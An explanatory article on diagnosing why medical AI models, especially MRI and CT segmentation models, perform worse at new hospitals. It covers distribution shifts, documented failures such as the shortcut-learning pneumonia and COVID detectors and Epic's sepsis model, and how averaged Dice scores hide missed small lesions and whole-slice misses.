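# Diagnosing why a medical AI model fails on a new patient population before retraining it

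## What it means to diagnose a failure at a new hospital

To build a medical AI model, developers gather scans or records from one or a few hospitals, experts mark the right answer on each, and training adjusts the model until its answers match theirs. The model often does worse when other hospitals adopt it. The patients and sites behind the development data are the source population, and the new patients and sites are the target population. The performance gap is the difference in the model's performance between the two populations on a stated metric. Diagnosing a failure means explaining that gap before retraining the model, by identifying which cases go wrong, what changed, how much of the drop each change accounts for, and what inside the model produces the error.

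Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it failed on outside data (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023, *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*). A decade later, Alvan Feinstein called probabilistic diagnosis fatally flawed because sites differed in how common diseases were, how accurately staff observed them, and how they defined what they observed.

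In an invented example, hospital A has built a model that outlines multiple sclerosis (MS) lesions, patches of damage in the brain, on MRI scans. Experts at each hospital outline the same lesions by hand, and the hospital scores the model against these outlines, which serve as the reference standard. The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The model's mean Dice score is 0.80 at hospital A and 0.62 at hospital B.

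Hospital B's gap of 0.18 could come from a different scanner, a different kind of patient, a stricter radiologist or a software bug. Retraining the model on a few hundred local scans outlined by the hospital's experts might close the gap, but it is a sensible response to only some of these causes.

### Four tasks, and the labels each one needs

"Monitoring" a medical model can mean any of four jobs. In practice, these jobs differ mostly in their need for labels, the expert answers for hospital B's own patients, which are slow and expensive to get.

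| Task | Question at hospital B | Data needed | Labels from B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a change in the data | Do B's scans differ from A's? | Scans from both hospitals | No |
| Detect a fall in performance | Does the model score lower at B? | B's scans, the model's outlines, expert outlines | Yes |
| Diagnose the cause | Why does it score lower? | Labelled scans from both, with records of scanner, protocol, patient and annotator | Yes, for most causes |
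| Repair the model | What would close the gap? | Depends on the cause | From none to a great many |

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how such systems degrade, gives formulas for the first two jobs. To detect a data change, a team measures the discrepancy δ between the distributions of the inputs X at two places and raises an alarm when δ(P₁(X), P₂(X)) exceeds a threshold. The check doesn't use the labels Y, so hospital B could run it in its first week. But an alarm does not establish harm, because B's scans may differ from A's in ways that don't affect the outlines. The check can also miss a real problem. If the only difference is that B's experts draw lesions differently, the scans will match A's but the Dice score will still fall.

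To detect a fall in performance, the team checks whether the metric has dropped below the validation score by more than a set margin, which requires labels. For cases without labels, Guan and colleagues describe a substitute, which is to track how often the model predicts each class and how confident it is over time. This test is weaker because outputs can change even when the model is working correctly. If B's patients have more severe disease, a good model should outline more lesions there, and that would set off an alarm based on outputs.

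Many studies stop after the second job. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger, more recent set of standard X-rays. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) The paper considered image date, immunisation, age, sex and disease severity, then suggested that a lack of generalisability may explain the result. That restates the drop without giving a cause, so it provides no basis for choosing a repair.

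### What can change between two hospitals

X denotes a scan and Y the expert's outline of it. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability that a particular scan and a particular outline occur together, and a distribution shift is any change in it between source and target. Lasko and colleagues argue that every failure of a probabilistic model to transport is due to a distribution shift, because anything specific to a site can affect the model only through the dataset.

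To see where the different shifts enter, it helps to add a third quantity, Z, for the patient's true condition, lesions included. Nobody observes Z directly. A scanner turns it into an image, and an expert looks at the image and produces an outline:

P(x, y) = Σ_z P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

This is a simplified variant of the causal diagram in Lasko and colleagues, where the disease is observed only through the way each site measures and records it. Each factor can change separately.

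Acquisition shift changes P(x | z), the step from patient to image. Hospital B has an older scanner that takes thicker image slices, so small lesions blur into the tissue around them. A patient scanned at both hospitals would have two different images.

Population shift changes P(z), the mix of patients. Hospital B sees people soon after their first symptoms, when their lesions are few and small, and small lesions are harder to outline well. The mix may differ even if the scanner is identical. Lasko and colleagues point out that many conditions consist of several subtypes, some easier to predict than others, so a change in the mix alone can raise or lower a model's score.

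Prevalence shift also changes P(z), but only by changing how common the condition is; its appearance stays the same. Suppose Hospital B scans many people with headaches who turn out not to have MS. The lesions at B look just like those at A, but more of B's scans have nothing to outline. On such a scan, a single wrongly marked point gives a Dice score of 0.

Annotation shift changes P(y | x, z), the step from image to label. If hospital B's radiologist skips lesions under three millimetres and hospital A's experts included them, the model scores lower at B even though it draws the same outlines it would have drawn at A. Annotation shift can also raise scores. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports that a pneumonia model scored 5–11% higher on outside images than on images from the study that had supplied its training data.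 The paper traces the improvement to the labels, since human readers agreed with one another on more of the outside images.

The machine-learning literature more often uses another pair of terms. In covariate shift, as Guan and colleagues define it, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays fixed. Hospital B scans older patients, say, but an expert shown any one scan would outline it the same way at either hospital. In concept shift P(Y | X) changes: after a revision of the guidelines, B's experts also outline a type of lesion that A's experts left out. (Prevalence shift goes by the name of label shift in this scheme.)

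These terms describe a statistical change without identifying its cause. Annotation shift is one kind of concept shift, but P(Y | X) can change for other reasons. A shade of grey that meant "lesion" on A's scanner may mean healthy tissue on B's. A change in prevalence also alters P(Y | X), by Bayes' rule, because any suspicious spot is less likely to be MS where MS is rare. A team that reports "concept shift" still has to find out whether the scanner, the radiologists' labelling or the patient mix is responsible.

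A data-pipeline fault changes the data the model receives, even though neither the patients nor the medicine has changed. For example, Hospital B's export software might send the wrong type of MRI sequence under the expected name, or skip a step that rescales brightness. Lasko and colleagues describe similar faults in patient records. Two hospitals that both use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, may file equivalent tests under different codes, and results can arrive in different or mislabelled units. The model then receives, in their words, "different variables with the same name". On a chart of input statistics, a fault like this can look the same as the effect of a new scanner.

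Sometimes the explanation lies at hospital A. If A's developers shuffled individual image slices into training and test sets, neighbouring slices of the same brain ended up in both, and the 0.80 was inflated from the start. Lasko and colleagues cite CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, whose developers at first split their data by image instead of by patient. They add that the model still failed at other sites after the correction, so a failure can have more than one cause.

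### A prevalence example

Suppose the MS model also raises a flag whenever it finds any lesion on a scan. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with lesions whom it flags, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of patients without lesions whom it leaves alone, is also 0.90. Clinicians mostly care about a third number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged patients who really have lesions:

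PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At hospital A, 20% of patients have lesions. Out of 1,000 patients, the model flags 180 of the 200 with lesions and 80 of the 800 without, so its PPV is 180/260, or about 0.69. At hospital B, 5% of patients have lesions. Out of 1,000 patients there, the same model with the same weights flags 45 of the 50 with lesions and 95 of the 950 without. Its PPV falls to 45/140, or about 0.32, so about two in three flags are false alarms.

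Other metrics give different results for the same 1,000 patients. Overall accuracy is 0.90 at both hospitals, and the share of unflagged patients who are free of lesions rises from 0.97 to 0.99. So the size and even the direction of the gap depend on the metric reported.

Lasko and colleagues observe that the prevalence of a disease's causes, such as diet, genes or exposure to drugs, varies between places, and that different causes can bring different forms of the disease. Sensitivity and specificity then change too, so a pure prevalence shift is best treated as a hypothesis to check.

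### Three documented failures

The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2021, which is old for this field. People still cite them simply as proof that models fail at new hospitals, but they show more than that.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from each other's sites and from Indiana University's hospital network. In three of five comparisons, the models performed significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data had the largest drop, from an AUC of 0.931 on new patients at those two hospitals to 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

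Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and in only 1.2% of NIH's. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data, and a separate network could identify either hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases. A model can therefore score well by using the hospital as a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the source data without being a sign of disease.

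Within a single hospital, where the shortcut is useless, the same model had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Indiana's 0.815 is no lower than either, though it rests on only 39 pneumonia cases (confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). So the internal score of 0.931 most needs explaining. Zech and colleagues tested the shortcut explanation by resampling the training data. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, they found no significant gap between the internal and Indiana scores. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, the internal score rose but the Indiana score did not.

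DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt COVID-19 detectors that other groups had published early in the pandemic. The positive images came from journal figures and websites and the negatives from NIH, so a model could use any difference between the two collections to predict the label. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

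This study stands out because DeGrave and colleagues also tested rival explanations for the performance gap. They tried simpler networks, but the gap remained. They then suspected concept shift, because journal figures tend to show visible disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. They relabelled the Spanish images to count only those where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap still remained. The remaining explanation was that the networks relied on shortcuts, such as the markers that show left and right on an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise some potential shortcuts, such as the patient's sex, equally well on the new data. A model that relies on shortcuts like these can pass an external test, so a small gap does not rule them out.

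The third case is a model that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. It was sold by Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital record software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Of the patients who set off an alert, 12% had sepsis.

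Part of that gap came from a disagreement over how to define sepsis. Epic had relied on billing records and dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores produced after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed on the onset and timing of sepsis. Much of this looks like annotation shift, though Michigan's stricter standard was also the one that mattered to patients.

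Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. Epic also changed the model's design, so the comparison cannot show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

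The sites still differed a good deal. Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. MetroHealth in Cleveland had higher specificity than Oregon Health & Science University (0.96 against 0.88) but lower PPV (0.20 against 0.26), because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth and PPV falls as prevalence falls.

### How common such drops are

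How much accuracy medical AI models lose on new patient populations is less clear than the famous cases suggest. The broadest recent figures come from *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026), which pooled 171 studies of AI models in clinical use, covering 209,772 patients. The models' average accuracy was 82.9% when the patients came from the country or city where developers had built the model, and 74.1% when they did not. Clinicians scored 77.3% and 76.3% in the same two groups of studies, so the models' clear lead in the first group disappeared in the second.

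The 8.8-point difference is between averages for different models working on different diseases, and nobody tested one model in both settings, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model typically loses when it is moved. Accuracy can also shift with disease prevalence. The literature search covered studies from 2000 to January 2024, so it includes few recent systems. The review makes it plausible that models do worse on average outside the setting where they were developed, but it doesn't show what share of them get worse or by how much.

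Evidence on a single model at many hospitals is cleaner but scarce. For Epic's first sepsis model, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside validations into a pooled AUC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, which means that chance explains almost none of the spread between results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that knew only the pooled AUC would have had little idea how well the model would work on its own patients.

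Lasko and colleagues suspect that real differences between sites cause many failures, but they knew of no experiment that had measured how much of the failure comes from these differences and how much from avoidable mistakes in development.

### Why the cause comes before retraining

Lasko and colleagues describe what usually happens when a model fails at a new hospital. Developers retrain it with that hospital's data and performance recovers there, but at a third hospital it can be nearly random again. Guan and colleagues warn that retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it had learned about earlier kinds of patients, including those with rare conditions.

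In the MS example, the right response to a Dice score of 0.62 depends on its cause. If the export software is broken, somebody should fix it, because retraining would only fit the model to broken files. If MS is rarer at hospital B, a different alert threshold may be enough. If B's scanner blurs small lesions, or its patients have a form of the disease that was rare at A, then paying for new training data is reasonable. If B's radiologist outlines lesions by a different rule, the model may not be at fault, but nobody can tell until the two hospitals agree on what counts as a lesion.

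A well-known pneumonia model shows what happens when people repair a model before diagnosing its failure. In 1997 researchers trained it to predict which hospital patients would die of pneumonia, so that low-risk patients could be sent home. The data made asthma look protective, because hospitals tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Researchers who examined this in 2015 treated it as a fault in the model and changed the asthma weight by hand. Lasko and colleagues think the 2015 researchers misread the problem. The model had correctly estimated how likely patients were to survive with the usual hospital care. Its users needed to know what would happen to patients at home, and no adjustment to the asthma weight could make the model predict that.

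## What an average Dice score hides

Hospital B's Dice score of 0.62 is a mean over patients, and each patient's score summarizes millions of decisions about which points in the scan belong to a lesion. Both steps lose information. A team that looks only at the mean can spend months explaining a gap that makes no difference to any patient, or miss one that changes treatment.

### The arithmetic of overlap

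A scan consists of voxels, small blocks that are the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. To score a segmentation (the technical name for an outline of this kind), a program compares the model's voxels with those in the reference standard. True positives (TP) are voxels that both the model and the experts marked as lesion, false positives (FP) are voxels that only the model marked, and false negatives (FN) are voxels that only the experts marked. Then

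Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The denominator of the Dice score is the combined size of the two outlines. Healthy tissue that the model correctly leaves unmarked doesn't enter the formula, so a model that marks nothing scores zero, as *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) points out. This is an advantage in brain scans, where lesions take up so little space that a model could label nearly every voxel correctly without finding any of them.

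The trouble starts when one patient has lesions of very different sizes. Suppose a patient has an old lesion of 20 mL and three new ones of 0.1 mL each, about 6 mm across. The model's outline covers 19 mL of the old lesion, strays over 1 mL of healthy tissue and leaves out all three new lesions. In millilitres, TP is 19, FP is 1, and FN is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3:

Dice = 38 / (38 + 1 + 1.3) = 0.94

The model has found one lesion in four. If it had outlined the three new lesions perfectly, the score would have been 0.95.

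The same boundary error also lowers Dice more for a small lesion than for a large one. If a model draws the outline of a round lesion 1 mm too tight all the way round, the Dice score is 0.91 for a 20 mL lesion but 0.44 for a 0.1 mL one. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* makes the same point about ordinary disagreement between experts, which lowers Dice more on small structures. So a population shift towards smaller lesions lowers mean Dice even when the model's outlines are off by the same distance at both hospitals.

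### Why three small lesions matter

Neurologists look for new lesions on T2-weighted MRI scans, on which MS lesions appear bright, because new lesions can reveal active disease in a patient who feels well. There is still no agreement on how many new lesions mean that a treatment has failed. *Assessing treatment response in multiple sclerosis* lists proposed cut-offs ranging from one new lesion to more than three, including a recent suggestion of more than two. With a cut-off of more than two, the example patient's treatment is failing according to the experts' outlines, but the model's outlines show no new lesions.

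Panels of specialists mostly treat such lesions as a reason to change treatment. A Greek panel concluded in *Building Towards Initiation, Moderation, De-Escalation and Cessation of Disease-Modifying Treatments* that new or enlarging lesions can justify a change of drug even without a relapse. *The use of high-efficacy disease-modifying therapies in multiple sclerosis* reports 98.1% agreement on a list of reasons for moving a patient early to a stronger drug, including a new T2 lesion.

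Clinicians are more cautious about changing treatment in everyday practice. *Value of Annual MRI Monitoring in Patients With Multiple Sclerosis* looked at patients on ocrelizumab, one of the stronger drugs. Scans showed new disease activity in 23 of them, but only three of the 23 changed treatment, and all three also had symptoms. *From MRI activity to treatment escalation in relapsing multiple sclerosis* (Buchka, Mansmann and Havla, 2026) adds that new lesions show inflammation but do not necessarily predict disability. A missed lesion may therefore change a patient's treatment, but how likely this is depends on the drug, the symptoms and the clinic's rule for changing treatment.

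### Counting lesions as well as voxels

Basit, Rashid and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* for scoring MS models lesion by lesion. Their program splits the model's and the experts' outlines into connected regions and matches each model region with at most one expert region. Two regions match only if the volume they share is more than 0.35 of the total volume they cover together. Lesion-wise sensitivity is the share of the experts' lesions that are matched.

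The study tested five models on two public collections of MS scans, MSSEG-1 (24 test cases) and MSLesSeg (22 test cases). nnU-Net, a segmentation network that many groups use as a baseline, performed best overall. With 1 mm cubic voxels, 100 voxels make 0.1 mL, so the new lesions in the example fall on the border between the second and third rows.

| Lesion size | nnU-Net sensitivity, MSSEG-1 | nnU-Net sensitivity, MSLesSeg | Range over five models, both collections |
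|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 voxels | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00–0.11 |
| 10–100 voxels | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.08–0.61 |
| 100–400 voxels | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.34–0.77 |
| Over 400 voxels | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.49–0.88 |

Most readers would consider a Dice score of about 0.78 decent. In two validation patients with that score, Basit and colleagues found the same pattern, with detection failures concentrated among the small lesions.

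The figures in the top row need careful interpretation because experts may not agree that such small spots are lesions. A ball of ten such voxels is less than 3 mm across, the size that hospital B's radiologist leaves out in the earlier example of annotation shift. The matching rule is also strict for tiny objects. If a model marks half of a six-voxel lesion and three voxels beside it, the two outlines share only three of the nine voxels they cover, and the program counts a miss. If a model draws two neighbouring lesions as one lump, the program can match at most one of them. A looser rule would give higher sensitivities from the same outlines, so readers need to know the matching rule to interpret a sensitivity.

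Sensitivity also needs to be read alongside precision, because a model could find every lesion by marking spots everywhere. Lesion-wise precision is the share of the lesions marked by the model that match a real one. For nnU-Net, it was below 0.10 in the smallest size group on both collections, so most of the tiny spots it marked counted as false alarms under this matching rule.

### Where the missing volume lies

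Dice adds up errors over the whole scan, and in doing so it discards their location. The algebra is short, and Wang (2026), in *Whole-Slice Misses Escape Round-Trip Filtering and Volumetric Dice*, sets it out for organs on CT. For image slice i, let Pᵢ be the area that the model marks, Gᵢ the area that the experts mark, and dᵢ the Dice score of that slice alone:

dᵢ = 2|Pᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / (|Pᵢ| + |Gᵢ|)

Multiplying dᵢ by its own denominator gives back twice the shared area. Adding this up over all slices, and dividing by the sum of the denominators, gives the Dice score of the whole volume:

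D = Σ wᵢ dᵢ, where wᵢ = (|Pᵢ| + |Gᵢ|) / Σⱼ (|Pⱼ| + |Gⱼ|)

So volumetric Dice is a weighted mean of the slice scores, where each slice's weight is the area the model marked plus the area the experts marked. When the model leaves a slice blank that the experts marked, Pᵢ is zero, so the slice scores zero but has only about half the weight it would otherwise have.

Suppose an organ spans ten image slices, with the same area on each. One model outlines it perfectly on seven slices and leaves three blank. The Dice score for the whole volume is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the true and predicted areas, so D = 2 × 7 / (10 + 7) = 0.82. A second model finds the organ on all ten slices but draws it too small, covering 70% of its area each time. Each slice scores 2 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.7) = 0.82, and so does the whole volume. In general, if a model misses a fraction f of the organ's volume and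 marks nothing outside it, D = 2(1 − f)/(2 − f), regardless of which parts it misses. The unweighted mean of the slice scores distinguishes these two models, at 0.70 for the first and 0.82 for the second.

Wang found the first pattern in SymmAdapt, a method that adapts an MRI-trained segmentation model to CT without the original training data. The model works on one image slice at a time. On CT scans from the public AMOS collection, it missed at least 30% of the spleen in 36 of 120 patients, and 71.8% of all the missed spleen lay on slices where the model had drawn almost nothing. About a quarter of slices had a Dice score below 0.1, but only 1.6% scored between 0.1 and 0.5. The mean volumetric Dice for the spleen was 0.108 higher than the mean over slices.

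SymmAdapt adapts to CT by self-training, which means the model's own outlines on unlabelled scans serve as labels for another round of training. This might well appeal to a hospital without local labels. To weed out bad outlines, the method generates an artificial image from each outline, segments that image, and keeps the original outline if the two outlines agree. This check passed 83% of the slices where the spleen was lost. When the first outline had no spleen, the outline from the artificial image usually had none either, so the two agreed. The next round then trained the model to label the spleen as background.

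Of the 773 slices lost before self-training, 746 (96.5%) were still lost afterwards, and the model lost another 195. Yet the mean volumetric Dice over four organs rose by 0.009, which on its own would look like a slight improvement.

Self-training explains only part of that persistence. The model's output depends partly on random noise, and Wang's main comparison used the same noise before and after self-training. When Wang reran the original model with fresh noise, 85.5% of the lost slices stayed lost. Compared with that rerun, self-training recovered fewer slices and lost more new ones.

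Counting the lost slices also suggested a repair that needs no training. Wang wrote a rule that fills a gap by copying the outline from a neighbouring slice and adjusting it to the brightness of the spleen. In 119 further patients, it recovered 38% of lost slices. The algebra holds for any model, but all of these results come from one family of models. Wang tried to add others, but none was accurate enough on the AMOS scans to compare, so it is unknown how often other models miss whole slices.

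### Averages over patients and over organs

Hospital B's mean of 0.62 could come from all 40 test patients scoring close to 0.62, or from 31 patients scoring 0.80, the mean at hospital A, and nine scoring zero. In the first case, something affects every patient, such as a new scanner. In the second, the model works as well for most patients as it did at hospital A but fails for nine, and the team should start by asking what those nine have in common.

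A model can have a higher mean Dice score than another and still fail outright more often. In *Deep learning segmentation of paediatric brain tumours using diffusion-weighted MRI*, Griffiths-King, Mulvany and colleagues (2026) compared ways of outlining tumours in 107 children. Their best model had a mean Dice of 0.55 but scored zero in 8.3% of cases, while one of their baseline models had a mean of 0.36 and scored zero in 2.8%. They concluded that their best model was probably not ready for its clinical task, citing its failure rate rather than its mean.

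In *Toward Detecting and Addressing Corner Cases*, Rajamani, Rajamani and colleagues (2023) examined a model that outlines the chambers and muscle of the heart and had high average Dice scores. In one patient, however, the model labelled the left ventricle as heart muscle and the muscle as the right ventricle on four of eight image slices, an anatomically impossible result. That patient's Dice scores were 41 to 63 points below the average. A list or histogram of scores by patient would have shown the case at once.

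The mean may not include every patient. If neither the model nor the experts mark anything, the Dice formula gives 0/0, and the team must decide whether to count that as a perfect score or leave the patient out. Two teams that choose differently can report different means for identical outlines. If a team leaves out every patient without disease, the mean also excludes any false alarms in those patients.

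When a model outlines several organs, its Dice score is also averaged across them. Barmperis, Menegaki and colleagues (2026), in *Organ Segmentation with Machine Learning Models*, trained ten networks on the AMOS scans with the same training recipe and scored 15 abdominal organs separately. Among the best eight networks, Dice differed by 1.4% on the liver and by more than 12% on the adrenal glands. In one patient, SegResNet missed the gallbladder almost completely (Dice 0.04), while the other nine networks found it. In a mean over 15 organs, missing one that would otherwise score 0.80 lowers the result by only 0.05.

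Barmperis and colleagues attribute this partly to the way Dice favours large structures, but that is not quite right. Within one outline, large lesions do dominate. In a mean over organs, however, an adrenal gland has the same weight as the liver, and the information disappears through plain averaging. (They left the background out of their mean; a team that counts it as another class will report a higher figure.)

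### Dice against tumour volume

For some tasks, doctors use a number calculated from the outline, so researchers can check whether Dice predicts the error in that number. PET scans show where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. Researchers have studied the total tumour volume on these scans, called the metabolic tumour volume, as a way to sort patients by risk. Kataria, Sabin and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models*, asked whether a good Dice score means that a patient's volume is right.

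Two formulas show why it might not. Write P for the model's total volume and R for the experts':

Dice = 1 − (FP + FN) / (P + R)

volume error = P − R = FP − FN

The Dice score depends on the sum of two errors, missed tumour and healthy tissue marked as tumour, while the error in the measured volume depends on the difference between them. For example, two patients might each have 50 mL of tumour. In the first, the model misses 12 mL of tumour and marks 12 mL of healthy tissue, so Dice is 0.76 but the volume is exactly right. In the second, the model finds all the tumour but also marks 15 mL of healthy tissue, so Dice is higher, at 0.87, but the volume is 30% too high.

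Kataria and colleagues looked for both kinds of patient in the predictions of LesionTracer, which had won autoPET III, a public competition for this task. They set a Dice threshold of 0.80 and a volume-error threshold of 25%. Of 489 patients with tumours, 82 (16.8%) passed only one test, 41 the Dice test and 41 the volume test. On average, a patient's outline contained 71.9 mL of wrongly labelled tissue, about a third of which cancelled out in the total volume.

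However, Dice and relative volume error were closely related across patients (a rank correlation of −0.75, where −1 would be perfect). When Kataria and colleagues compared five published models, mean Dice and mean volume error ranked them in the same order. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so this match is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). A hospital that chose among the five by mean Dice alone would also have chosen the model with the lowest mean volume error. Kataria and colleagues note that an earlier study of lung tumours found that Dice and volume accuracy favoured different methods, so the agreement may not carry over to other tasks.

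Diagnosing a model, unlike choosing one, requires identifying the patients for whom it fails, and the error measure used can greatly change which patients are identified. Kataria and colleagues listed the 25 patients with the largest volume error in percent and the 25 with the largest volume error in millilitres, and only one patient was on both lists.

A small error in total tumour volume can also hide missed lesions. In 236 of the 489 patients, all five models missed at least one lesion, though not always the same one. Only three patients had a volume error above 25% under all five. Most of the missed lesions were small and faint, and those missed by LesionTracer typically made up 0.3% of a patient's tumour volume. The detection rule was also generous, since a single overlapping voxel counted as finding the lesion.

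All five models had trained on the patients in the test, which seriously limits these results. For LesionTracer, Kataria and colleagues could work out which patients each of its five component networks had not seen during fine-tuning, and they used the predictions for those patients in the patient-by-patient analysis. But an earlier stage of training had used the same scans with their labels. Training on the test patients probably has a large effect on the scores. LesionTracer had a mean Dice of 0.77 and a mean volume error of 37.5% in that analysis, compared with 0.90 and 7.3% for the model as distributed, although combining five networks accounts for some of the difference. Its errors might be larger still at a new hospital.

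The scans also came from a single centre, some of the smallest "lesions" may be stray fragments of the experts' outlines, and the two thresholds are illustrative and have no clinical standing. A second test used LesionTracer with another tracer, PSMA, and found a similar rate of disagreement (74 of 368 patients). Most of those 74 had a poor Dice score but an accurate volume.

### Boundaries and expert grades

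Surface distances measure how far apart two outlines are. The most common is HD95, the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance. Of all the points on the two outlines, 95% lie within this distance of the other outline. Normalised surface Dice gives the share of the surface that lies within a set tolerance of the other outline, such as 1 mm. Both measures matter in radiotherapy, where an outline that strays two centimetres into a healthy organ is worse than one that fits slightly loosely everywhere, even if the two have the same Dice score.

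In the comparison by Barmperis and colleagues, the two weakest networks scored 10–12% below the best group on Dice, but their HD95 was three to four times as large (17–20 mm against 5–7 mm). HD95 is of little use for finding small missed lesions, because it excludes the largest 5% of distances and a single 0.1 mL lesion next to a 20 mL one makes up less than 3% of the total surface.

A more direct approach is to ask the people who will use the outlines to grade them. Dwivedi, Sharkey and colleagues (2023), in *External validation, radiological evaluation, and development of deep learning automatic lung segmentation*, built a model that outlines the lungs on CT and proposed a four-point grading scale, RadSeg. A score of 0 means no outline, 1 a clinically significant error, 2 a minor error without clinical significance, and 3 no clinically significant error. The model's mean Dice on 12 test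 scans was 0.990. Radiologists found no clinically significant errors in 176 further scans from the same hospital and one in the 28 scans from another hospital, where the model had included a gas-filled oesophagus in the lung. Dwivedi and colleagues argue that such an error barely affects Dice because the lungs are so large. This is plausible, but they did not compute Dice for the scans from the other hospital.

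Grading is practical for hospital B because an expert can grade a model's outline without drawing one. But the expert must grade the outline for a particular use. *Opportunistic Promptable Segmentation* (2026) asked two radiologists whether an outline of a tumour was acceptable for clinical measurements as it stood, after minor adjustments or only after major ones. It also reported the error in the resulting measurement of the tumour's longest diameter. *Comparison between artificial intelligence-based and manual organ delineations* asked whether an outline was good enough for planning radiotherapy, and mixed the model's outlines with human ones so that graders did not know which were which.

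Ziegeler, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *Automated thigh muscle segmentation using foundation models*, compared Dice scores with radiologists' grades on MRI scans of 258 people. Two radiologists graded each muscle group's outline as having no issue, a minor issue or a major one, and they agreed well with each other. The overall correlation between grade and Dice was only −0.16 (negative because a higher grade meant a worse outline). Ziegeler and colleagues then tested whether low Dice scores could be used to detect errors, flagging anyone whose score was more than two standard deviations below the mean. In the three larger muscle groups, this caught between 12% and 17% of the major errors.

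These outlines were meant to measure muscle volume, and many of the errors that radiologists noticed made no difference to the average bias in volume. When Ziegeler and colleagues removed the faulty outlines, that bias improved by just 0.06 mL. The errors may still matter for individuals, since overestimates and underestimates cancel in an average. In the adductors, where major errors were most common, removing the faulty outlines narrowed the range that contains 95% of individual volume errors from about ±29 mL to about ±25 mL.

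Dice agrees better with expert opinion in some other tasks. *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep−learning segmentation model* reports correlations between Dice and cancer specialists' usability scores of 0.67 for head and neck tumours and 0.5 for affected lymph nodes. Since Dice is a fair guide to expert opinion in some tasks and a poor one in others, a team cannot tell how well it works for theirs without checking on its own cases.

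Applied to the patient with one old lesion and three new ones, the measures give these results:

| Measure | What it detects | Result for this patient | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Total mismatched volume | 0.94 | Small lesions beside large ones; where errors lie |
| Lesion-wise sensitivity | Lesions left out | 1 of 4 | False lesions; badly drawn outlines |
| Volume error | A wrong total | 1.5% too low | Errors that cancel; small lesions |
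| HD95 | Outlines that stray far | Depends on where the new lesions are | A single small lesion |
| Expert grade | Errors that matter for a stated use | Depends on the use | Errors too subtle to see |

The first four need only the model's and the experts' outlines, so a hospital that can compute Dice can compute the others without extra labelling.

### Choosing the measure from the task

The idea of choosing metrics based on the clinical task comes largely from *Metrics Reloaded*, a framework that Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues published in 2024. According to Rajamani and colleagues, it identifies three ways validation goes wrong: researchers frame the problem badly, choose a poor metric, or apply a good metric badly. Under the framework, researchers first write a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of the task, and use it to select metrics. Basit and colleagues wrote one for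 MS. In early disease, when lesions are few and small, a model must above all detect them without false alarms. Later, it must measure existing lesions precisely enough to show whether they have grown.

Practice has only partly followed. Barmperis and colleagues say that benchmarks have not changed, citing two large CT projects, TotalSegmentator and AbdomenAtlas, that still lead with a single average Dice score. The autoPET competitions also measure the volume of missed lesions and of false ones, but according to Kataria and colleagues they do not directly measure the error in a patient's tumour volume. These few examples don't show what share of studies still relies on Dice alone.

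### Defining a failure before the diagnosis starts

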